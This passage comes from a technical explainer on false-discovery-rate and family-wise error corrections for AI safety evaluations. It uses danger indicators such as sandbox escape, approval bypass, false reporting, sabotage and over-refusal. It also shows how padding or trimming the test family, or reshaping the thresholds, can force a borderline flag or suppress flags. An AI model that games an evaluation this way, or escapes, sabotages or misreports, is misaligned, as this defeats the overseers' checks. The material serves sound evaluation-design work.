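The evidence needed to flag one indicator also depends on how many others are flagged. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 indicators and one has a p-value of 0.02, while the rest show nothing. BH does not flag it, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.05/50 = 0.001. Now suppose the evaluator adds 50 indicators that are certain to fire, perhaps tests for well-known weaknesses. The original indicator moves to rank 51 of 100, where the threshold is 51 × 0.05/100 = 0.0255, and BH flags it even though the evidence for that danger has not changed.

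The FDR guarantee still holds. The list now has 51 flags, at most one of which is false, so the FDP is at most 2%. But that low figure is little help to anyone who has to act on the one doubtful flag. In the running example, 13 additions of this kind would be enough to flag sabotage (F). Adding ten unremarkable indicators would have the opposite effect. It would halve every threshold, and BH would no longer flag sandbox escape or pathogen advice.

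Padding can loosen BH only so far, because BH's highest threshold is α. At α = 0.05, it never flags a p-value above 0.05. Methods that estimate π₀ may not have this limit. Simply Statistics' *I can make any p-value statistically significant with adaptive FDR procedures* (2015) demonstrates this with q-values, which restate each p-value as an estimated FDR. A p-value of 0.8 had a q-value above 0.99 when the accompanying null hypotheses were true, but 0.0001 when it was surrounded by many tiny p-values.

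### Who decides which indicators form a family

Statisticians call the set of tests that share one error rate a family. Padding and selective reporting both work by manipulating which tests are in the family, and no theorem determines which tests belong there. *Platform Trials* (2023) discusses medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. A statistician could treat each comparison as its own family, with no correction, or put all the trial's comparisons in a single family. The paper describes this decision as partly subjective but not arbitrary, and recommends involving clinicians and other experts. For an AI evaluation, this would mean consulting specialists in each kind of danger and the people who will decide on the release.

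*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a family more definitely, as a set of tests from which the researcher could have picked the strongest result to report. The study corrects jointly for several interventions compared with the same baseline, but leaves its main comparison uncorrected because that comparison was chosen in advance. By this definition, all the indicators that a release committee will scan for signs of trouble belong in one family. A test that everyone expects to fire does not belong in it, because nobody would present its result as a finding.

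*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) is more permissive, arguing that error control should match the claims researchers formally report. If an evaluator claims only that a system gives dangerous pathogen advice, the relevant error rate is the one for that claim, and the p-value of 0.023 is sufficient. This argument is reasonable when the evaluator set out to test only that claim, but much less convincing when the evaluator ran ten tests and reported whichever came out positive.

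Pooling unlike tests can produce too many flags in one group and too few in another. In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) reanalysed brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. A single BH analysis with α = 0.1 flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, he found 281 flags in the front and none in the back. Pooling had made locations in the back easier to flag because the front had many strong results, and locations in the front harder to flag because the back's results were weak. Similarly, pooling biological indicators that rarely fire with cyber indicators that mostly do could make the biological ones too easy to flag.

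Testing indicators in separate families can also raise the chance of flagging a completely harmless system. With three independent families, each tested at 0.05, such a system has about a 14% chance of receiving at least one flag. Efron argues that splitting an analysis does little harm to FDR control, but this is less reassuring when every indicator is harmless.

The evaluator should fix each family of hypotheses before testing, however they are grouped. The proof of BH assumes a fixed list, so it doesn't cover one that someone extends or trims after seeing the p-values. Fixing the family in advance stops anyone from adding tests that are sure to fire in order to get a borderline result flagged, or tests that are unlikely to fire in order to keep it from being flagged. A developer could still plan to include tests whose outcomes are already known from an earlier model. The plan should put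 those tests in a separate family, and someone with no stake in the release should approve the plan.

### A halt or a follow-up investigation

The choice between the FWER and the FDR depends largely on what happens after a flag. In an AI evaluation, a flag might halt something or only start an investigation. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends Holm's rule for confirming claims and BH for screening.

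If any flag halts the entire release, BH with independent tests keeps the chance of an unjustified halt to 5%, as Holm's rule does. This is because only a harmless system can be halted unjustifiably, and for such a system the FDR equals the FWER. The main advantage of Holm's rule here is that it does not require independence, which is doubtful when one judge model scores every indicator.

The difference is much larger when each flag triggers its own disruptive action, such as disabling a feature. Suppose that 25 of 50 independent indicators measure real dangers and are certain to fire. The chance that BH also flags at least one harmless indicator is about 48%, so the developer would disable something unnecessarily in almost half of these evaluations. Holm's rule keeps that chance below 5%.

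The same figures are easier to accept if a flag only leads to a day of further testing. BH would raise about 0.7 false flags per evaluation on average, so less than one of about 26 days of testing would be wasted, and the evaluator would be more likely to notice the less obvious dangers. The table below uses the sandbox test again, with 200 trials, a threshold rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%. It assumes that some of the other indicators are certain to fire and that the rest show nothing.

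| Other indicators certain to fire | Holm threshold | Chance that Holm's rule flags this system | BH threshold | Chance that BH flags this system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 0.0005 | 35% | 0.0005 | 35% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.010 | 63% | 0.030 | 79% |
| 50 of 99 | 0.001 | 35% | 0.0255 | 79% |

BH has no advantage when the list contains only one danger. When about half of the indicators fire, its power hardly depends on the length of the list, whereas Holm's rule loses almost half of its power as the list grows from ten indicators to 100. BH keeps its power because other flags loosen its threshold, which is also what makes padding possible. This is a benefit if those flags belong in the same family and a flaw otherwise.

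The evaluator can also use both methods in sequence. Goeman and Solari note that exploratory researchers can tolerate some false positives because they expect later validation experiments to remove them. In the running example, the evaluator could use BH to select A to E, run new trials on those five indicators, and apply Holm's rule to the new p-values alone. The first threshold would then be 0.05/5 = 0.01 instead of 0.005. The new trials must be independent of the old ones because the evaluator chose these indicators for their low p-values, and any luck that lowered those p-values would also affect a second test on the same data.

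## How correlation between indicators affects Benjamini–Hochberg

The proof of BH assumed independence, which is doubtful when the indicators share a judge. Whether correlation breaks the guarantee depends largely on its direction. BH usually remains valid if a chance error that makes a harmless indicator (one whose null hypothesis is true) look dangerous also tends to make the other indicators look more dangerous. If the same error tends to make real dangers look safer, the FDR can rise above α.

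### The form of dependence that BH tolerates

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH works under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). The definition uses increasing sets. A set D of possible lists of p-values is increasing if raising any p-value in a list that belongs to D always gives another list in D. For example, the lists for which BH raises fewer than three flags form an increasing set, because higher p-values never lead to more flags. The p-values are PRDS if, for every increasing set D and every harmless indicator i,

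$$\Pr\big((p_1,\dots,p_m)\in D\;\big|\;p_i\le t\big)\quad\text{never decreases as } t \text{ increases.}$$

PRDS means that the weaker the evidence from a harmless indicator, the more likely it is that the evidence from the whole list is weak. The "subset" in the name is the set of true null hypotheses, so indicators of real dangers need not be positively related to one another. Under PRDS, BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, the same bound as under independence.

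The best-known example is a set of one-sided tests with normally distributed test statistics. A count of successes over many trials, as in the sandbox test, is approximately normal. The p-values from these tests are PRDS if the statistic of each harmless indicator has a correlation of zero or more with the statistic of every other indicator. A judge that scores some batches of transcripts more severely than others would create positive correlation.

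### Why the guarantee survives

A weaker condition than PRDS is enough for the proof. Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, separated what a procedure does with the p-values from how the p-values depend on each other. For BH, let T = αR/m be the final threshold, which depends on the data through the number of flags R. Their condition on the dependence then amounts to

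$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{p_i\le T\}}{T}\right]\le 1\quad\text{for every harmless indicator } i,$$

where the numerator is 1 if BH flags the indicator and 0 otherwise, and the ratio counts as 0 when there are no flags. A threshold fixed in advance always satisfies this, by the definition of a p-value. The condition can fail when the threshold moves in response to the p-value.

FDR control follows. When a harmless indicator is flagged, it adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R equals (α/m) × 1/T. Each harmless indicator therefore contributes at most α/m in expectation, and all m₀ together contribute at most π₀α.

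It remains to show that PRDS implies the condition. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2019) includes a short proof of a closely related result, and the same argument works here. Split the expected contribution of indicator i according to the number of flags. Since pᵢ is at or below αr/m with probability at most αr/m,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac1r\,\Pr\!\left(p_i\le\tfrac{\alpha r}{m},\,R=r\right)\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Pr\!\left(R=r\;\middle|\;p_i\le\tfrac{\alpha r}{m}\right)$$

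The probabilities on the right have different conditions, so they need not add up to 1. Let Fᵣ be the probability that R ≤ r given pᵢ ≤ αr/m, with F₀ = 0. Each term on the right is Fᵣ minus the probability that R ≤ r − 1 under the same condition. The lists with R ≤ r − 1 form an increasing set, so under PRDS that second probability is at least Fᵣ₋₁. Each term is then at most Fᵣ − Fᵣ₋₁. Adding these bounds cancels everything except Fₘ, so the sum is at most Fₘ, which is at most 1.

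The argument relies on few properties of BH. *The p-filter* (2015) extends the inequality to other thresholds that depend on the whole list of p-values, so the inequality is also useful for procedures that handle indicators in groups.

The condition can fail, for example, with ten indicators of which only one is harmless. Lyu and Wang (2026) worked out the worst case exactly in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*. At α = 0.05, BH's thresholds are 0.005 apart. In the worst case, when the harmless indicator's p-value lies between the thresholds for ranks r − 1 and r, exactly r − 1 indicators of real danger fire. That is just enough for BH to flag the harmless indicator too, which then makes up 1/r of the flagged indicators. The FDR is 0.005 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 1.5%. This is still below 5%, but almost three times π₀α, which is 0.5%.

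### Floods of false alarms

Even where BH is valid, correlation can produce false alarms in large groups. For example, suppose 100 harmless indicators are perfectly correlated, so that they always share one p-value. BH's threshold at rank 100 is 0.05, so it flags all 100 indicators if the shared p-value is at or below 0.05 and none otherwise. A harmless system therefore receives 100 false flags in 5% of evaluations, and the FDR is exactly 5%, which is within BH's guarantee.

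With 100 independent harmless indicators, the FDR is also 5%, but about nine in ten evaluations with any false flags have only one. The average number of false flags per evaluation is about 0.055, compared with 5 under perfect correlation. The FDR is the same because every flag on a harmless system is false, so the proportion of flags that are false is 100% whether there is one flag or a hundred.

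Such floods of false flags can also occur when some dangers are real. If the list also includes ten indicators of real dangers, all certain to fire, 95% of evaluations will produce ten flags, all of them true. The other 5% will produce 110 flags, of which 91% are false. The FDR is about 4.5%, which describes neither kind of evaluation well. Su (2018), in *The FDR-Linking Theorem*, notes that statisticians have long recognised that the FDP can vary widely under strong dependence.

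Holm's rule makes large groups of false flags much rarer. It would flag the 100 correlated indicators only if their shared p-value were 0.0005 or less, which happens once in 2,000 evaluations. An evaluator who prefers BH for its power should treat many simultaneous flags as a possible sign of a common cause. Running fresh trials will usually remove false flags that arose by chance. If the judge has a constant bias, the same flags will return, so it makes sense to change the judge as well.

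### The failure for two-sided tests

A two-sided test checks for a change in either direction, such as whether a new model scores higher or lower than its predecessor on a metric. If the statistic X has a standard normal distribution when nothing has changed, the two-sided p-value is the probability of a value at least as far from zero as X.

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that BH controlled the FDR for such tests whatever the correlations. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2024) reviewed several simulation studies that supported this belief, but noted that nobody had a general proof. It developed alternatives that are proven to control the FDR. These methods adjust each p-value according to the correlations, then choose a testing level that compensates for the adjustment, so the evaluator must know the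 correlations.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved the conjecture. Dobriban gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes, the model produced a counterexample, a proof and code for the numerical part, all of which Dobriban then checked.

The counterexample has three blocks of tests, all influenced by a shared standard normal variable Z. In an AI evaluation, Z might be a random shift in how the judge reads transcripts.

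| Block | Share of tests | Average value of the statistic for a given Z |
|---|---|---|
| True null hypotheses | 96% | 0.3Z |
| Weaker real effects | 1% | 2.4 − 0.3Z |
| Stronger real effects | 3% | 4.4 − 0.72Z |

Independent noise brings the variance of every statistic up to 1. When Z is −2.5, the statistics for the real effects average 3.15 and 6.2, well above their usual levels, so BH raises more true flags and its threshold loosens. The null statistics shift down to an average of −0.75. Unusually low values count as evidence in a two-sided test, though not in a one-sided test for high values, so in a two-sided test this shift produces more false flags just when the threshold is loose. When Z is +2.5, the null statistics shift up and the real effects become harder to detect. BH then loses many of its true flags, and a larger share of the flags it raises are false.

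The numerical part of the proof shows that the average FDP varies widely with Z. With very long lists and α = 0.01, the FDP averages about 0.6% when Z is within 1 of zero, at least 3.6% when Z is between −3 and −2, and at least 6.4% when Z is between 2 and 3. Averaged over all values of Z, the FDR is above 1.04%, which is only slightly more than 1% but enough to disprove the conjecture.

Positive correlation would not prevent BH's mistakes in Dobriban's model. Reversing the sign of a statistic reverses its correlations with all the others but leaves its two-sided p-value unchanged. If the statistics for all the real effects changed sign, every correlation would be positive and BH would make exactly the same mistakes.

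Correlation is less of a problem when the system is harmless on every indicator. In that case, BH flags at least one indicator exactly when the Simes test rejects the global null. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of two-sided tests, the Simes test is valid under every correlation structure if α is small enough. For three tests, α = 0.05 is small enough.

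### How far the FDR can exceed its level

In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) constructed worse cases for two-sided tests and extended the analysis to one-sided tests. If the list is long enough, the FDR in his examples comes as close as desired to the following values.

| Level α | FDR, two-sided tests | Ratio to α | FDR, one-sided tests | Ratio to α |
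|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 1.36 | 0.0183 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.0629 | 1.26 | 0.0810 | 1.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.1209 | 1.21 | 0.1516 | 1.52 |
| 0.20 | 0.2314 | 1.16 | 0.2796 | 1.40 |

The true worst case may be higher. For one-sided tests, the values in the table come from the formula

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\pi}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}+\Pr\!\left(Z>\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where log is the natural logarithm and Z is again standard normal. Divided by α, this grows without limit as α shrinks, so no fixed multiple of α can bound the FDR at every level. The growth is very slow, though. The ratio reaches 3 only when α is about one in 100 million.

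As with Dobriban's example, most of the excess comes from rare evaluations. In Lei's two-sided construction at α = 0.05, the FDP is close to 5% in about 84% of evaluations, but nearly every flag is false in about 0.3% of evaluations.

The one-sided construction needs negative correlations, because without them the p-values would be PRDS. Lei made the harmless indicators positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the indicators of real dangers. When chance raises the harmless indicators, it therefore raises many of them together and lowers the indicators of real dangers.

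Lyu and Wang found a case with eight one-sided tests that is small enough to check by hand. Six of the tests are harmless and two measure real dangers. Three of the harmless tests have a p-value equal to a random number U between 0 and 1, and the other three have a p-value of 1 − U. At α = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.00625 apart. The p-value for the first real danger is 1 when U is at or below 0.01875, and 0.028 otherwise. The p-value for the second follows the same rule with 1 − U in place of U.

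| Smaller of U and 1 − U | What BH flags | FDP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01875 | Three harmless indicators | 1 | 3.75% |
| 0.01875 to 0.03125 | Three harmless indicators and both real dangers | 3/5 | 2.5% |
| Above 0.03125 | Nothing | 0 | 93.75% |

The FDR is 3.75% + 3/5 × 2.5% = 5.25%, or 1.05 times α. In the top row, one real danger has a p-value of 1 and the other's p-value is above the threshold at rank 4, so BH flags neither and every flag is false. In the middle row, the three harmless p-values are too high for BH to flag on their own, but the two real dangers bring the list to five, which raises the threshold enough for BH to flag all five.

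Lyu and Wang proved that when a single random quantity drives every statistic and all correlations are +1 or −1, eight is the smallest number of tests for which the FDR can exceed α, and the FDR stays below 1.135α for any number of tests. They also found that with less extreme correlations, the FDR for a list of fixed length approaches π₀α as α shrinks, unless at least one harmless indicator is almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, with some other indicator. Short lists with moderate correlations are therefore fairly safe when α is small, but long lists are not, because the correlations that involve harmless indicators can be arbitrarily weak in Lei's two-sided construction.

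When all the indicators are harmless, negative correlation can raise the probability of a false flag only slightly. If no two one-sided statistics are positively correlated, Lyu and Wang's bound on the probability of any false flag is 5.15% at α = 0.05, however many tests there are.

### An upper limit when the harmless indicators agree

These examples show how high the FDR can go, but an evaluator also needs an upper limit. Su found one that holds when the harmless indicators are positively dependent among themselves, however they relate to the real dangers. For one-sided normal tests, this condition means that no two harmless indicators are negatively correlated.

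The proof is short. Suppose BH raises R flags, of which V are false. Let q₍ⱼ₎ be the j-th smallest p-value among the m₀ harmless indicators. BH has flagged the indicator with p-value q₍ᵥ₎, so that p-value is at most αR/m, which means that R is at least m q₍ᵥ₎/α. The FDP therefore satisfies

$$\frac{V}{R}\le\frac{\alpha V}{m\,q_{(V)}}\le\frac{\pi_0\alpha}{S_0},\qquad S_0=\min_{1\le j\le m_0}\frac{m_0\,q_{(j)}}{j}$$

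S₀ is the Simes statistic for the harmless indicators alone. Because they are positively dependent, S₀ is at or below any x with probability at most x. The FDP also cannot exceed 1. Its average is therefore largest when S₀ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\pi_0\alpha+\int_{\pi_0\alpha}^{1}\frac{\pi_0\alpha}{x}\,dx=\pi_0\alpha\left(1+\log\frac{1}{\pi_0\alpha}\right)\le\alpha+\alpha\log\frac1\alpha$$

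At α = 0.05, the limit is about 0.20 regardless of the number of indicators. If half of the indicators are harmless, the limit falls to about 0.12.

Su also showed that no better limit is possible under this assumption when α is small and the list is long. In his worst case, an adversary sees the harmless p-values and then makes exactly enough real dangers fire to get the harmless indicators flagged. Real test results are unlikely to be arranged so precisely. If the adversary does not know the smallest harmless p-value, the logarithmic factor disappears. For one-sided normal tests, the worst case at α = 0.05 lies between Lei's 8.1% and Su's 20%, because Lei's harmless indicators satisfy Su's assumption.

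Shang and Guo (November 2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, drop the requirement that harmless indicators be positively dependent. They allow normal statistics with correlations of either sign, in one-sided or two-sided tests. The correlation between tests k places apart in the list need only shrink at least as fast as 1/(log k)^c for some c > 1, which is a slow rate. The FDR is then at most a constant times α, however long the list.

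The constant is too large to be useful in practice. When all null hypotheses are true, it is about 15 at α = 0.05, even in examples where every correlation is below 1%. This would allow an FDR of over 70%. The result is also better suited to measurements with a natural order, such as neighbouring positions along a genome, than to danger indicators, which have no such order. A shared judge can make the first indicator as strongly correlated with the last as with the second.

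### Indicators that pull in opposite directions

Most danger indicators are one-sided, so the main concern is negative correlation between a harmless indicator and a real danger. Harmful compliance and over-refusal could easily be negatively correlated. Anthropic's audit scores models on both, and a judge has to decide whether an ambiguous reply counts as help or as a refusal. If the judge leans towards "help" in one evaluation, compliance scores will rise and refusal scores will fall.

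Take an extreme case with five compliance indicators and five over-refusal indicators. The system is harmless on compliance but refuses too much, by 3.6 standard errors on each over-refusal test. The judge's leaning is the only source of error. It adds the same amount, Z standard errors, to every compliance score and subtracts it from every over-refusal score. BH at α = 0.05 then behaves as follows:

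- In about 2.5% of evaluations, Z is above 1.96. BH flags all five compliance indicators and none of the over-refusal ones, so every flag is false.
- In about another 2.5%, Z is between 1.64 and 1.96. BH flags all ten indicators, and half of the flags are false.
- In the rest, BH raises no false flags.

The FDR is about 3.7%. If the judge's leaning had pushed all ten scores in the same direction, it would have been 2.5%, which is π₀α. Errors in opposite directions therefore raise the FDR by about half, but it stays below 5%. Lyu and Wang proved that a single group of identical harmless indicators cannot push the FDR above α, regardless of the other indicators. The more serious problem is that when Z is above 1.96, the report describes an overcautious model as too compliant, and a developer who acted on it would make the model refuse even more.

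Evaluators can look for this pattern if they score all the indicators on the same transcripts. They do not know which indicators are harmless, so they would need to check every pair. With 500 independent transcripts, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.045, which is small enough to reveal a strong conflict between compliance and refusal but too large to rule out weak negative correlations. Putting over-refusal in a separate family would remove the most obvious conflict, and it also makes sense because the two problems have opposite remedies. However, it would raise the overall chance of flagging a harmless system.

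Lowering α to allow for Su's limit is a poor solution for a short list. To guarantee an FDR of 5%, an evaluator would have to run BH at α = 0.0087. In the running example, this would flag only exploit writing (A). Holm's rule, which is valid under any dependence, flags A, B and C. For lists of up to about 175 indicators, even the harmonic correction, which is also valid under any dependence, is less strict than Su's adjustment.

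Checking the signs of the correlations does not show whether BH controls the false discovery rate for two-sided comparisons between models. If only increases in a metric would be alarming, the evaluator can switch to one-sided tests, for which BH does control the rate under positive correlation. Otherwise, BH may still be a reasonable choice for screening, because the known cases where it fails are contrived.

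The bounds for normal statistics require joint normality, so they do not cover every kind of shared error. In the earlier example, where an occasional fault makes six harmless indicators fire together, the statistics are not jointly normal, even if each one looks normal by itself. Without joint normality, the FDR of BH with ten indicators can reach 14.6% at α = 0.05.

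## The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for arbitrary dependence

The figure of 14.6% comes from a theorem that Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (2001). However the p-values depend on each other, BH satisfies

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\pi_0\,\alpha\,H_m,\qquad H_m=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m$$

For ten indicators, the harmonic sum H₁₀ is 2.93, so the bound on the false discovery rate of BH at level 0.05 can be as high as 0.05 × 2.93 = 0.146. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) runs BH at level α/Hₘ instead of α, which brings the bound back to π₀α. BY assumes only that each p-value is valid by itself.

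### Where the harmonic sum comes from

The proof concerns one harmless indicator. BH's thresholds divide the range from 0 to α into m intervals of width α/m, or 0.005 in the running example. BH never flags an indicator whose p-value is above α, so only these intervals matter.

Suppose the harmless p-value falls in the j-th interval, between (j − 1)α/m and jα/m. It is then above the threshold for rank j − 1, so BH can flag it only by raising at least j flags in total, and this false flag makes up at most 1/j of the list. If the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it falls in each interval with probability α/m. Its average contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore at most

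$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\alpha}{m}\cdot\frac1j=\frac{\alpha}{m}H_m$$

Adding the contributions of all m₀ harmless indicators gives π₀αHₘ. The bound also holds if harmless p-values tend to be higher than uniform ones, because a higher interval has a smaller 1/j.

For example, pathogen advice (E) has a p-value of 0.023, which is in the fifth interval, so BH can flag it only if it also flags at least four other indicators. Under independence, a harmless indicator adds at most 0.005 to the false discovery rate, because the other p-values do not depend on its own. Under arbitrary dependence they can, and the limit rises to 0.0146. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) describes the worst case as one where the number of flags is always just large enough to include the harmless indicator.

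### A dependence that reaches the bound

Guo and Bhaskara Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, showed that this worst case can occur, so no smaller divisor would make BH valid under every dependence. Their construction is simplest when all ten indicators are harmless. A random draw gives each number n from 1 to 10 with probability α/n, and otherwise gives no number. If it gives n, then n randomly chosen indicators share one p-value from the n-th interval. All other p-values are above α.

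| Indicators that share a p-value | Range of that p-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.005 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.005 to 0.010 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.020 to 0.025 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.5% |

Every p-value is valid because it lands in the n-th interval with probability α/n × n/10 = 0.005. BH flags all n indicators whose p-values land there, and every flag is false. The FDR is therefore the sum of α/n for n = 1 to 10, which is 14.6%.

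A real fault would have to be oddly precise to do this, affecting either one indicator strongly or ten barely enough, and never ten strongly. The earlier fault, by contrast, pushes six random indicators below 0.05 in one evaluation out of twelve. If each affected p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and the six are either identical or independent of each other given the fault, BH raises flags in 60% of the faulty evaluations, so the FDR is exactly 5%. Whatever the dependence among the six p-values, the FDR can't exceed 1/12, or 8.3%, because BH raises no flags without the fault.

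Guo and Bhaskara Rao also give a version for lists that include real dangers. They concede to a referee that this version is very artificial, because indicators of real dangers may tend to have higher p-values in it than harmless ones.

### The price, and the comparison with Holm's rule

The divisor is 2.93 for 10 indicators, 5.19 for 100 and 7.49 for 1,000. *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019) notes that it lies between log(m + 1) and 1 + log m, so making the list ten times longer adds only about 2.3. In the running example, BY's thresholds rise in steps of 0.0017 instead of BH's 0.005.

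| Rank | Indicator | p-value | BY threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, exploit writing | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | B, approval bypass | 0.0021 | 0.0034 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | C, false reporting | 0.0061 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | D, sandbox escape | 0.012 | 0.0068 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | E, pathogen advice | 0.023 | 0.0085 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | F, sabotage | 0.041 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |

BY flags only A and B, because C's p-value of 0.0061 is above its threshold of 0.0051 and no later indicator meets its own threshold. Holm's rule also flags C, and it gives a stronger guarantee under the same weak assumptions because it controls the FWER as well as the FDR.

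The loss can be worse on real data. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of 35 psychological and classroom measures in children with low-level lead exposure. BH flags nine measures, and a method that controls the FWER flags two. BY would flag none if applied to the p-values as printed.

BY does badly when few indicators fire because its first threshold is α/(mHₘ), which is even stricter than Bonferroni's α/m. A lone danger on a list of ten needs a p-value of 0.0017 instead of 0.005. BY's thresholds then rise steadily, while Holm's stay low until most of the list has fired. At rank i, BY has the higher threshold when

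$$i\,(m-i+1)>m\,H_m$$

With two to nine indicators, BY's threshold is never higher than Holm's. With ten, it is higher only at ranks 5 and 6, by about 2%. With 100 indicators it is higher from rank 6 to rank 95, and with 1,000 from rank 8 to rank 993. Benjamini and Yekutieli give a rule of thumb that BY is more powerful than Holm's rule once the flagged share of the m hypotheses reaches about log(m)/m.

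The table below adds BY to the earlier comparison of Holm's rule and BH, in which the sandbox test has a true rate of 10%, twice its threshold.

| Other indicators certain to fire | Chance that Holm's rule flags this system | Chance that BY does | Chance that BH does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 of 9 | 63% | 63% | 79% |
| 50 of 99 | 35% | 53% | 79% |

The order of testing also matters, because BY works down from the largest p-value and Holm's rule works up from the smallest. If nine indicators all had p-values of 0.015, BY would flag all nine and Holm's rule none. The evaluator has to choose between the two methods in advance, because running both and reporting the longer list would guarantee only that the FDR is at most 10%.

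Some refinements recover part of the lost power without assuming anything about dependence. Guo and Bhaskara Rao apply BH's thresholds from the smallest p-value upward and stop at the first failure. This prevents mediocre p-values from being flagged just because there are many of them, and it reduces the divisor for ten indicators to 1.84. Their rule flags A, B and C in the running example. In a blood pressure trial with eight hypotheses, it flags four, while BY flags two. However, Holm's rule flags the same number as theirs in each example and offers a stronger guarantee.

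*A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) improves on BY for discrete test statistics, such as counts of successes. With 200 trials, the sandbox test can produce a p-value of 0.0058 or 0.0027 but nothing in between. A harmless system therefore meets a threshold of 0.005 at most 0.27% of the time, which leaves room for a looser threshold. Xu and colleagues' closed version of BY also never flags fewer indicators than BY.

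### Reshaping the thresholds

BY is one member of a large family of rules that Blanchard and Roquain showed to be valid under arbitrary dependence. The evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the ranks, giving rank i a weight νᵢ, and then uses these thresholds in place of BH's:

$$\text{threshold at rank } r=\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{r} i\,\nu_i$$

In the interval argument, the j-th interval now has width αjνⱼ/m, and a harmless indicator whose p-value lands there makes up at most 1/j of the flags. That interval therefore adds at most ανⱼ/m to the indicator's contribution to the false discovery rate. Because the weights add up to 1, the indicator's total contribution is at most α/m. BY uses weights νⱼ proportional to 1/j. Putting all the weight on rank 1 gives Bonferroni's correction.

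Putting all the weight on a later rank k creates an all-or-nothing rule. If at least k p-values are at or below kα/m, the rule flags all of those p-values, and otherwise it flags none. In the running example, the choice of k makes a large difference.

| Rank with all the weight | Cutoff | Indicators flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.010 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.015 | A to D |
| 5 | 0.025 | A to E |
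| 6 | 0.030 | None |

If the evaluator puts all the weight on rank 5, they flag the same five indicators as with BH, but with FDR control under arbitrary dependence. If they put all the weight on rank 6, they don't flag even exploit writing. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) points out that reshaped thresholds never flag more indicators than BH does.

Reshaping therefore requires a good guess, made before seeing the results, about how many indicators will fire. That guess could be based on results from an earlier model. The choice of weights also needs oversight, because a developer who wanted to report no fired indicators could put all the weight on the last rank, so that the rule flags nothing unless every p-value is at or below 0.05.

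An evaluator using BY may also report only some of the flags, within limits. *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (2007) shows that the guarantee covers any list of flags whose p-values all meet the threshold for a list of that length. The evaluator could therefore report exploit writing (A) alone, because its p-value of 0.0004 is below the rank 1 threshold of 0.0017. Approval bypass (B) has a p-value of 0.0021, which is above that threshold, so it could be reported only alongside A.

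### Using a known dependence

Fithian and Lei's conditional calibration adjusts each indicator's threshold to the actual dependence instead of guarding against every dependence. It calculates how much the indicator would contribute to the FDR under that dependence, then tightens or loosens the threshold to keep the contribution at or below α/m.

For normal test statistics with known correlations, the calculation first separates out the part of the other scores that is unrelated to the indicator being tested. Suppose two scores with a correlation of 0.5 are 2.0 and 2.5 standard errors. The part of the second score unrelated to the first is 2.5 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.5. Holding this part fixed, a first score of z would give a second score of 1.5 + 0.5z. A program can then run BH for every possible z and average the first indicator's share of the flags, using the known distribution of z for a harmless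 indicator.

The program then chooses the loosest cutoff that keeps this average within α/m. The cutoff applies to the indicator's q-value, which is the lowest level at which BH would flag it. Pathogen advice has a q-value of 0.046, so BH flags it at 0.05. If negative correlations reduced its cutoff to 0.04, the new method would not flag it. The calculation also relies on an estimate of how many indicators will be flagged. If the actual number is lower, the program may have to remove some flags at random.

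Fithian and Lei's method usually improves greatly on BY. They prove that one version flags everything BY flags under any dependence that fits the model, and that another version flags everything BH flags under positive dependence.

However, the evaluator has to know the dependence. If the evaluator estimates the correlations from shared transcripts, the guarantee is only approximate. Removing flags at random could also be hard to defend if a release depended on one of them.

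*Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) develops methods that need less information. The evaluator draws a graph linking the indicators that may depend on each other, but doesn't have to specify how strongly. This could suit an evaluation that uses separate transcripts and judges for biological and cyber indicators. If one judge scores everything, the evaluator has to link every pair of indicators, so the graph doesn't exclude any dependence.

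### Whether the worst case is worth guarding against

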